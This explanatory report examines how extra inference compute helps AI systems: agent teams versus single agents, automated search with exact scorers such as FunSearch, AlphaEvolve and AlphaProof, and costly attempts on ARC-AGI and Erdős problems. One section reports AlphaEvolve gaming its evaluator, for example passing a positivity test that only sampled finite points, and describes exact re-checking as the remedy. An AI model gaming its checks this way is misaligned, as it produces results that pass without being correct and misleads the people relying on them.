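Speeding up one chain uses only a small part of a large compute budget, so a laboratory has to use most of the rest to run more agents. In some studies, a team easily beats a single agent, and in others the single agent does as well or better. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in how many tokens and how much time the single agent gets.

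### What the single agent gets

Suppose ten agents work on a task for an hour. If a single agent also gets an hour, it writes about a tenth as many tokens, and the comparison shows how much a team helps under a deadline. If it gets as many tokens as the whole team, it needs about ten hours, and the comparison shows which uses the compute better. If both continue until more tokens and time stop helping, the comparison shows whether the team can solve problems that one agent can't.

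Many reported gains come from looser comparisons. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Research, a team of agents, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test. But the team used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from teamwork.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat one direct answer from a single model. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of these when the single model could answer several times and combine the results, for example by majority vote.

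In one of the audited studies, five agents debated for two rounds. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, but a majority vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time. The vote was also much cheaper, because agents in a debate have to read one another's answers. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, the same tokens would pay for

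*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes itself, as opposed to reading them in the prompt. For five agents, two rounds and an *r* of ½, that is 20 answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a rule from this. If a team does no better than a single agent that used fewer tokens, coordination has added nothing, because giving the single agent the team's full token budget could only have helped it. If the team does better, its extra tokens may explain the lead, so a study can show a gain from coordination only if the single agent gets at least as many tokens as the team.

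### Equal tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested one agent and five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, and gave the single agent and each team the same limit on reasoning tokens. The table shows the average percentage of right answers for the single agent and three of the teams, over two question sets and four models from 2025. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In the ensemble, the agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

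| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. From 500 tokens on, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, and it used far fewer of its allowed tokens than the teams did. By 10,000 tokens, the debate and the ensemble had caught up, and more reasoning no longer helped the single agent much.

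Tran and Kiela attribute this to information lost when one agent hands work to another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it was written from, so a single agent that used its whole context perfectly would do at least as well as the team. Real models don't use their context perfectly, so Tran and Kiela deliberately damaged the context. The sequential team overtook the single agent when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced 70% with random ones. With 30% damaged, the single agent stayed ahead, and adding irrelevant sentences never reversed the order. They ran these tests on one small model with 1,000 reasoning tokens.

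The questions involved no tools, which limits how far the results carry over to agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a study from Google and MIT, tested nine models on six kinds of task that need tools. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator, agents in a decentralised team debate, and a hybrid team combines the two. The table shows average success rates in percent.

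| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Software issues | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

Across all the tests, the teams averaged 0.3% below the single agent. Each team got about the same total number of working rounds as the single agent, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers these budgets only approximately equal. Judging by the study's figures for success per thousand tokens, the teams used 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens. By the rule above, the teams' losses still count against them, but some of their gain in financial analysis may have come from the extra tokens.

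Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best. The best team still improved on the single agent in office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was already well above the threshold. In command-line tasks, the single agent was well below it, but the best team gained almost nothing. The term in their statistical model that produces the threshold was also not statistically significant under their stricter tests.

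Team size also ranged from one to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents.

Larger teams struggled partly because the budgets were small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. A single agent took about seven turns, with nearly 700 tokens for each. The fitted curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, with about 30 tokens for each. A team with millions of tokens would not be so short of tokens per turn, so the best team size in this study is weak evidence about the best size for a large laboratory.

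### Equal time

Teams of agents do much better than a single agent with the same deadline. Understanding AI reports results from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Going from one agent to ten gave the largest improvement, and adding more agents helped much less. With two hours to work, however, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. The smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

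Economists use a number called lambda (λ) to describe this kind of saving. If *N* workers work on a task together,

speed-up = *N*^λ

With λ = 1, 100 workers finish 100 times as fast as one, while with λ = 0 extra workers make no difference. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because a value below 1 means workers get in one another's way or repeat one another's work.

To estimate λ, a researcher can time teams of different sizes as they reach the same result. If team *B* has more agents than team *A*, then

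λ = log(time of *A* / time of *B*) / log(size of *B* / size of *A*)

If ten times as many agents finish a task four times sooner, λ is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6. According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, so ten times as many agents finish roughly three to five times sooner. Ord notes that economists' estimates for teams of people are similar.

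| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.6 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Total compute, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 6 times |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 | 16 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 | 40 times |

At λ = 0.6, a task that takes one agent 100 hours would take 100 agents about six hours and 10,000 agents about 24 minutes. The smaller team would use about 630 agent-hours and the larger one about 4,000. The range in Ord's estimate matters more as the team grows. The highest λ gives about 1.6 times the speed-up of the lowest with ten agents, and more than six times with 10,000.

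The formula also explains why studies with different budgets reach different conclusions. If λ is 0.6, 100 agents do 16 times as much in an hour as one agent does, but they use 100 times as many tokens. If the single agent got the same number of tokens and 100 times as long, it would do about six times as much as the team. The same λ therefore predicts both the findings of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* and the Opus 5.5 results. A λ below 1 also predicts that smaller teams catch up. At 0.6, ten agents would need about eight hours to match what 100 agents do in two, and 30 agents would need about four.

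But no single λ can hold for every team size. The formula lets the speed-up grow without limit, while Amdahl's law caps it for any task with work that must run in sequence. If one agent needs 100 hours and at least one of those hours must run in sequence, 10,000 agents can't finish in 24 minutes. The figure for 10,000 agents is an extrapolation that holds only for tasks with little serial work.

Token use can also grow faster than team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens that teams of different sizes used to build web applications. The total rose with team size, whereas it would have stayed the same if agents had divided a fixed job perfectly. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that point the total grew faster than the team. The measurements don't cover the quality of the applications, so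 a larger team may still have been worth the extra tokens.

### No shortage of tokens or time

The formula for λ assumes that one agent would eventually finish the task. A team solves harder problems only if that is false.

The most direct test comes from a paper that researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released on 17 September 2026. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. The result covers a few examples, and whether it holds more widely is an open question, according to the newsletter.

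The context window may explain why a single agent can get stuck however long it works. Epoch AI gives the example of five independent subtasks. An agent that does them in order still has the first four in its context when it starts the fifth. If each takes 100,000 tokens, its context grows to 500,000, while five agents would need only 100,000 each. Together, the five agents would look back at earlier tokens only about a fifth as many times, and none would be distracted by the others' subtasks.

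Software projects are an obvious test, because an agent may have to keep every file it opens and every test log it reads in its context. ODSC's *Scaling Inference Compute with Coding Agent Teams* describes work by Nouha Dziri of Cohere Labs, who tested whether a coordinated team could get around a single agent's context limit on large codebases.

If the context window is the cause, a single agent might also overcome this limit with good compaction, saved notes or calls to fresh copies of itself. An agent that calls copies of itself is already a small team, so a team's advantage may come from having several separate contexts, whether or not the agents communicate.

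*AutoSwarm* (2026), a system that forms and coordinates teams automatically, also reports gains on long tasks. On LongCLI-Bench, its pass rate was 10 percentage points above the baseline agents' with MiniMax-M3, 12.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 with GPT-5.6-Luna. The gains appeared in both runs with each model. The pass rates don't show whether the baseline agents would have caught up if given more tokens, so they are weaker evidence than a test with unlimited budgets.

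The evidence against teams at high token budgets is also limited. Tran and Kiela removed the token limit for a series of Gemini models, and the single agent still matched or slightly beat the sequential team. But the test questions have short answers and fit easily in one context, so a single agent was unlikely to fail on them.

### Division of labour

The largest gain in the Google study came from financial analysis, a task that splits well. One agent could look at regulatory news, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent working through the sources in order looked at too few of them.

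The Minecraft tasks show the opposite. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory check to another, although the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning.

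Agents can also decide for themselves how to divide the work. In an Anthropic experiment, one group of agents searched for security flaws in areas assigned in advance, and another group coordinated. The coordinating agents could move to wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. They built their own tools, and some specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated search to outperform uncoordinated search.

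When agents search for flaws, a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents depend on one another, as they do in large software projects. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, an account by the coding-tool company Cursor, Lin describes a team of agents that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

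### Duplicated work and lost information

Agents that don't know what the others are doing tend to repeat one another's work. Kim and colleagues measured redundancy, the overlap between what different agents did, at 0.41 to 0.50, where 1 would mean all agents did the same thing. Some overlap is useful because it lets agents catch mistakes, but success rates in the study fell when redundancy rose above about 0.5.

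Handoffs lose information even when the work is well divided. In one set of 1,175 questions, Tran and Kiela found 124 that a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent answered correctly and the sequential team got wrong. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning, but the team left it out of the final answer. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent, and often drifted from the question. That breadth helped on 72 other questions, which only the team got right.

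Agents can also catch mistakes when they hand work to one another. In the Google study, teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. A coordinator helped most with forgotten facts. Single agents lost track of something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom, misunderstood messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases.

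### Copies with the same blind spots

Most teams consist of copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. If all the copies also read the same prompt, messages between them can't add information about the answer, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves for ideal reasoners. Real models can still benefit from the extra thinking in a discussion, but they could spend the same tokens thinking on their own.

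Messages can add information if the agents have seen different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Any two tosses together give no clue to the answer, but all three determine it. In practice, agents may fail to share or use what they know. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with an open model, agents that each held part of the evidence debated a question with four choices and scored below random guessing.

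Discussion can also spread mistakes. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. *PACE* shows that discussion raises the agents' average accuracy only if it starts below

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy would rise to 66% after one round, and agents that start at 90% would fall to 84%. This may be one reason teams help less when a single agent is already good at a task. The calculation keeps *a* and *b* constant, whereas real agents are probably more likely to switch when most of the others disagree.

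Mixing different models in a team has had limited success so far. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on web research. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. Decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in each. Many of these mixtures paired a strong model with a weak one, so the results don't rule out a gain from mixing equally strong models that make different mistakes.

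### Training agents to cooperate

Nearly all the models in these experiments had learned to work alone, and researchers used prompts to make them work in teams. For Claude Research, Anthropic wrote separate roles such as "search subagent" and told the lead agent how many others to start. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that training would replace such prompts, as it had replaced prompts like "let's think step by step". An agent trained in a team could learn when to ask for help, how to divide a task and how to avoid changing a file that another agent is editing.

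Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models this way, and that Noam Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". There seems to be no published comparison of the same model with and without this training, so people outside the companies can't tell how much it adds. Teams look better in 2026 than they did in 2025, but the models are also more capable. Brown gives the model far more credit than the team for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

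Cooperative training could raise λ by reducing duplicated work and lost information. An increase from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the speed-up from 16 to 25 with 100 agents, and from about 250 to 630 with 10,000. Such training would do little for tasks like the Minecraft crafting, where each step depends on the one before it, leaving a second agent nothing useful to do.

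## What can massive search achieve when answers can be checked automatically?

For some problems, a computer program can measure exactly how good an answer is, for example by counting the points in a configuration, timing a piece of code or checking every step of a formal proof. A search can then run as a loop in which a model proposes candidates, the program scores them, the system keeps the best, and the model proposes variations on those.

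An exact score removes the limit that a faulty checker puts on search. Picking the highest-scoring candidate also becomes safe, because the best of 10,000 candidates can't be worse than the best of the first 1,000.

Returns still fall. If the candidates are independent and no two score the same, the latest of *k* candidates is the best so far with probability 1/*k*. The expected number of records in *k* attempts is therefore

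1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k* ≈ ln *k* + 0.58

This is about 7 for 1,000 attempts, 14 for a million and 21 for a billion.

Search can do far better by building on the best candidates. Suppose a good solution needs 15 changes to a starting program, and each proposal has a 1% chance of containing the right next change. The chance of getting all 15 in one proposal is one in 10³⁰. But if every right change raises the score, the system can keep each one and build on it, so finding all 15 takes about 1,500 proposals.

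### Search in games

Games were an early success for large searches because the rules settle who won. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) traces this history. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second and used hand-written rules to discard bad lines of play. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) used one neural network to propose moves in the board game Go and another to judge positions, and it beat the best human players while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was much stronger with search than without it, and its strength rose more steeply with thinking time than that of conventional engines.

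*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search can replace training. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He rated them in Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points until the network played perfectly.

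Jones then varied the number of positions the networks searched per move from 1 to 512. A network with ten times the training compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search. This implies that 15 times the search is also worth about 500 points, or roughly 130 points per doubling, so a player that searches twice as much would win about two games in three.

Jones notes that a much simpler game gives nearly the same result. Each player draws a number of random values proportional to its compute, and the highest value wins. A player with *r* times the compute then wins with probability *r*/(*r* + 1), which is two-thirds for a doubling. He acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also rises smoothly with training compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

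For a single problem, search is much cheaper than training because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position. If the Hex exchange rate held for a model that cost $100 million to train and $100 to run on a problem, $1,500 of search on that problem would be worth as much as raising the training budget to $1 billion. In Hex, training can't replace any more search once the search is down to one position, and a player that already plays perfectly gains nothing from more search.

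### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) applied the loop to open problems in mathematics. Its system, FunSearch, searches for a program that builds a solution rather than for the solution itself.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, where each point is a list of *n* digits that are each 0, 1 or 2. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given *n*. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to *n* = 6. For *n* = 8 there are about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, too many to try one by one.

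The team wrote most of the program, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the allowed point with the highest priority. The language model writes only the function that assigns priorities, and a function's score is the size of the resulting set. In each prompt, the model receives two earlier functions in order of score and a request for a better one.

FunSearch keeps separate populations of programs, called islands, to stop the search from settling on one idea too early. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

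A typical FunSearch run used 15 copies of the language model to write programs and 150 ordinary processors to score them. The results took about a million samples in total. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, the largest known at the time. It also raised the best lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with each added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The team then noticed a symmetry in the winning program that helped them raise the bound further. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap between the two bounds remains.

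The team chose a fast language model over a better one and found that the choice made little difference. Because the search is random, they ran it several times on some problems and reported the best result.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and that it performs better with a better underlying model. Better training therefore replaced much of the search here too. Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples, it can practically use about 100 compute-hours to score each one, whereas FunSearch needed a score within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve saves some of this compute by testing new programs on easy cases first and dropping those that do badly.

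One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find ways to multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the school method takes 64 multiplications and a 1969 method by Volker Strassen takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries may be complex numbers. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 couldn't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. The winning program came from 15 successive changes to the starting code. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14, leaving two where it fell short.

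On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. For many of these problems, it evolved programs that search for a construction. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

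Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both successes and failures in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They also tested how compute affects the search. On one problem, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the published record much sooner than runs with two, but made more model calls in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more per token, so it beat the record for less money, only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

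That harder problem was to find a small Nikodym set in a *q* × *q* grid, which is a set such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When *q* is a square number, mathematicians know how to leave out about *q*^(3/2) points. On its own, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q*, which is far fewer for large *q*. When the team told it that the smaller size was possible, without saying how to reach it, it improved immediately and eventually matched the known result.

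Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. It found a better way to schedule jobs in data centres, simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs) without changing what the circuit computes, and sped up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) later applied it to code that computes on encrypted data.

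These reports come mostly from Google, though outsiders can check the mathematical constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### The matrix multiplication record of 2026

In August 2026, AlphaEvolve helped lower the best proven upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent *ω*, a much-studied number in computer science, from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). The number of operations needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^*ω*. The school method gives an exponent of 3, repeated use of the 48-multiplication method gives about 2.792, and more theoretical methods go lower.

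The problem suits this kind of search because an earlier theorem turns it into a numerical one. Any set of numbers that meets certain constraints proves an upper bound on *ω*, and a better score means a tighter bound. The team first rewrote the calculation to run on AI chips, which let them adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000. That produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve then produced the rest by revising the optimisation program.

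Each trial of a revised program took about five hours on one GPU. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but 1,000 trials would take 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The practical gain is tiny. For matrices with a million rows, the new exponent saves about 0.2% of the operations, ignoring constant factors. The last three improvements, published in 2024, 2025 and 2026, lowered the bound by 0.000314, 0.000213 and 0.000162. Dupont and colleagues think this approach could bring further modest gains, but that larger ones probably need new mathematical ideas.

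### What the score has to be like

The score has to be hard to game. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluator instead of solving the problem, which they call the "cheating phenomenon". In some problems, for example, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator could only test it at a finite number of points.

For example, if the evaluator tests a function only at multiples of 0.1, cos(20π*x*) − ½ passes because it equals ½ at each of those points, even though it is −1½ halfway between them. In other cases, the system exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model that it could query.

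One remedy is to search with a fast approximate score and check the winner exactly. Dupont and colleagues rounded their solution to fractions and recomputed everything without rounding errors. Where they couldn't calculate a logarithm exactly, they replaced it with a fraction that could only weaken the bound. The final bound is therefore valid even if the search's scores were inaccurate.

The score also has to be quick to calculate, because the loop calculates it thousands or millions of times. At 20 minutes each, scoring a million programs would take one processor 38 years, or 150 processors about three months.

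Finally, a candidate that comes closer to a solution should score higher. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, the aim is to place as many cylinders as possible so that each touches all the others. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, which doesn't increase as two cylinders move closer until they touch.

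People usually have to design such a score. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may come from how clearly the problems were defined at the start. More compute can't replace this work if nobody has decided what the program should measure.

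### AlphaProof and partial credit for proofs

A formal proof checker is hard to fool and takes little compute, but it only checks whether a proof is valid. It rejects a proof that is one step short just as it rejects nonsense, so a search that relies only on the final verdict can't identify which failed attempts are worth developing.

Splitting a proof into lemmas that are checked separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and each attempt at a lemma succeeds 10% of the time. The chance of proving all ten in one attempt is one in ten billion. If the checker can approve each lemma separately, the proof takes about 100 attempts at individual lemmas. Someone still has to find the right lemmas, and a bad split can include a lemma that is false.

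AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean, a formal proof language (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). At each point, a neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests possible next steps, Lean carries them out, and a tree search decides which of the resulting positions to explore. A step may split the goal into several subgoals, all of which AlphaProof has to prove. Lean lets users mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", so AlphaProof rejects any step that contains it.

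The network also estimates how many steps remain, which gives the search a graded score before the proof is complete. If a goal splits into several subgoals, the estimate counts only the longest branch, which favours proofs with less serial depth. For example, a split into two branches of 10 steps each scores better than a split into branches of 18 and 2, although both need 20 steps in total. A wrong estimate only wastes compute, because Lean still checks the finished proof.

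If the search fails, AlphaProof can generate many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, try to prove or disprove them, and train its network on the results. This lets it learn from easier versions while the original remains unsolved.

The table shows the percentage of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of compute per problem. The last two rows include this extra training.

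| Average compute per problem | High-school competitions | Past olympiad problems | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

From the first row to the last, compute rises by a factor of 360,000. Each tenfold increase adds, on average, about 4.5 percentage points on the olympiad problems and about 5 on the Putnam problems. Results were still improving at 500 TPU-days, but each further point took far more compute than the one before. These figures exclude the main training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days.

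At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of problem-specific training, far longer than contestants get. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model guessed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

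It didn't solve either of the two combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging objects. With the most compute, it solved 75.7% of past olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The checker is equally reliable in all three subjects, so the gap must come from how well the system finds proofs.

### Where this kind of search runs out

Slow evaluation limits how many candidates a search can test and how quickly it can build on them. If each improvement builds on the last and a trial takes five hours, 15 improvements in a row take at least 75 hours, however many trials run in parallel. Novikov and colleagues shorten each trial by dividing its evaluation among machines where possible.

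Searching for examples also answers only part of many questions. Finding a cap set of 512 points proves that one exists, but it doesn't prove that no larger one does. For this reason, AlphaEvolve could improve only one side of a bound in many of Georgiev and colleagues' problems. They found that it worked best on constructions that known methods could already reach but nobody had taken the time to find, and that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

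In a few cases, other AI systems supplied the missing proof. AlphaEvolve found a family of three-dimensional Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Google's Deep Think then proved a formula for their size, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand.

Because the loop needs an automatic score, Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments done by hand, which rules out much of biology and chemistry. Even in mathematics, Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research often requires new ones. Lean can check a proof that uses a new definition but can't score how useful the definition will be.

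## What have the largest efforts on a single problem shown?

In December 2024, OpenAI spent thousands of dollars' worth of compute on each of 100 puzzles. In September 2026, Epoch AI spent hundreds of dollars at a time on open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI spent millions on a single one. Both organisations published enough figures to estimate how much the extra compute helped.

### Six samples or 1,024

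ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, performed on 100 private puzzles at two settings.

| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
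| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra compute went entirely into parallel scaling. The larger setting solved about 12 more puzzles for about $453,000 more, or $38,000 per additional puzzle. The puzzles solved at the smaller setting cost about $35 each, and ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

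A logarithmic cost axis makes this difference look small, because a straight line through the two results rises 5.3 points for every tenfold increase in cost. On a linear axis, if the cheaper result were one millimetre from zero, the other would be about 17 centimetres from zero.

Two results are also too few to determine the shape of the curve. If the score rose by the same number of points with another 172-fold increase in compute, it would reach about 99%, at roughly $784,000 a puzzle. But the first increase also roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3-preview failed, and if the next one halved it again, the score would reach only about 94%.

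Ord says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that scaling up training is even less efficient, since halving the remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. He also points out that o3-preview wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

OpenAI hasn't explained how the system chose among its samples, though ARC Prize guessed that a second model rated them. At the larger setting, the system may have failed some puzzles by picking a wrong answer when a right one was among its 1,024 samples. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which probably raised its scores at both settings.

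Even in 2024, large compute budgets weren't the only way to get a high score. ARC Prize reported that many low-compute programs from a public contest, combined, could score 81% on another private set of puzzles. It also expected the cost of systems like o3 to fall dramatically.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less compute available. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. On puzzles it solved at both medium and high, it consistently used more tokens at high.

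### Sixty-eight open problems

Erdős problems are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution he thought would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a checker verified the proof and confirmed that the model hadn't changed the statement.

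GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest this is modest for an important open problem.

GPT-6 Astra could spend more than the limit. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices yet, so the test used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a third problem, solved for $405. The run itself solved three problems and, judging by these figures, cost about $37,000.

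Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring infinite graphs | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
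| 1, on sets whose subsets have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on how many edges a graph can have | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

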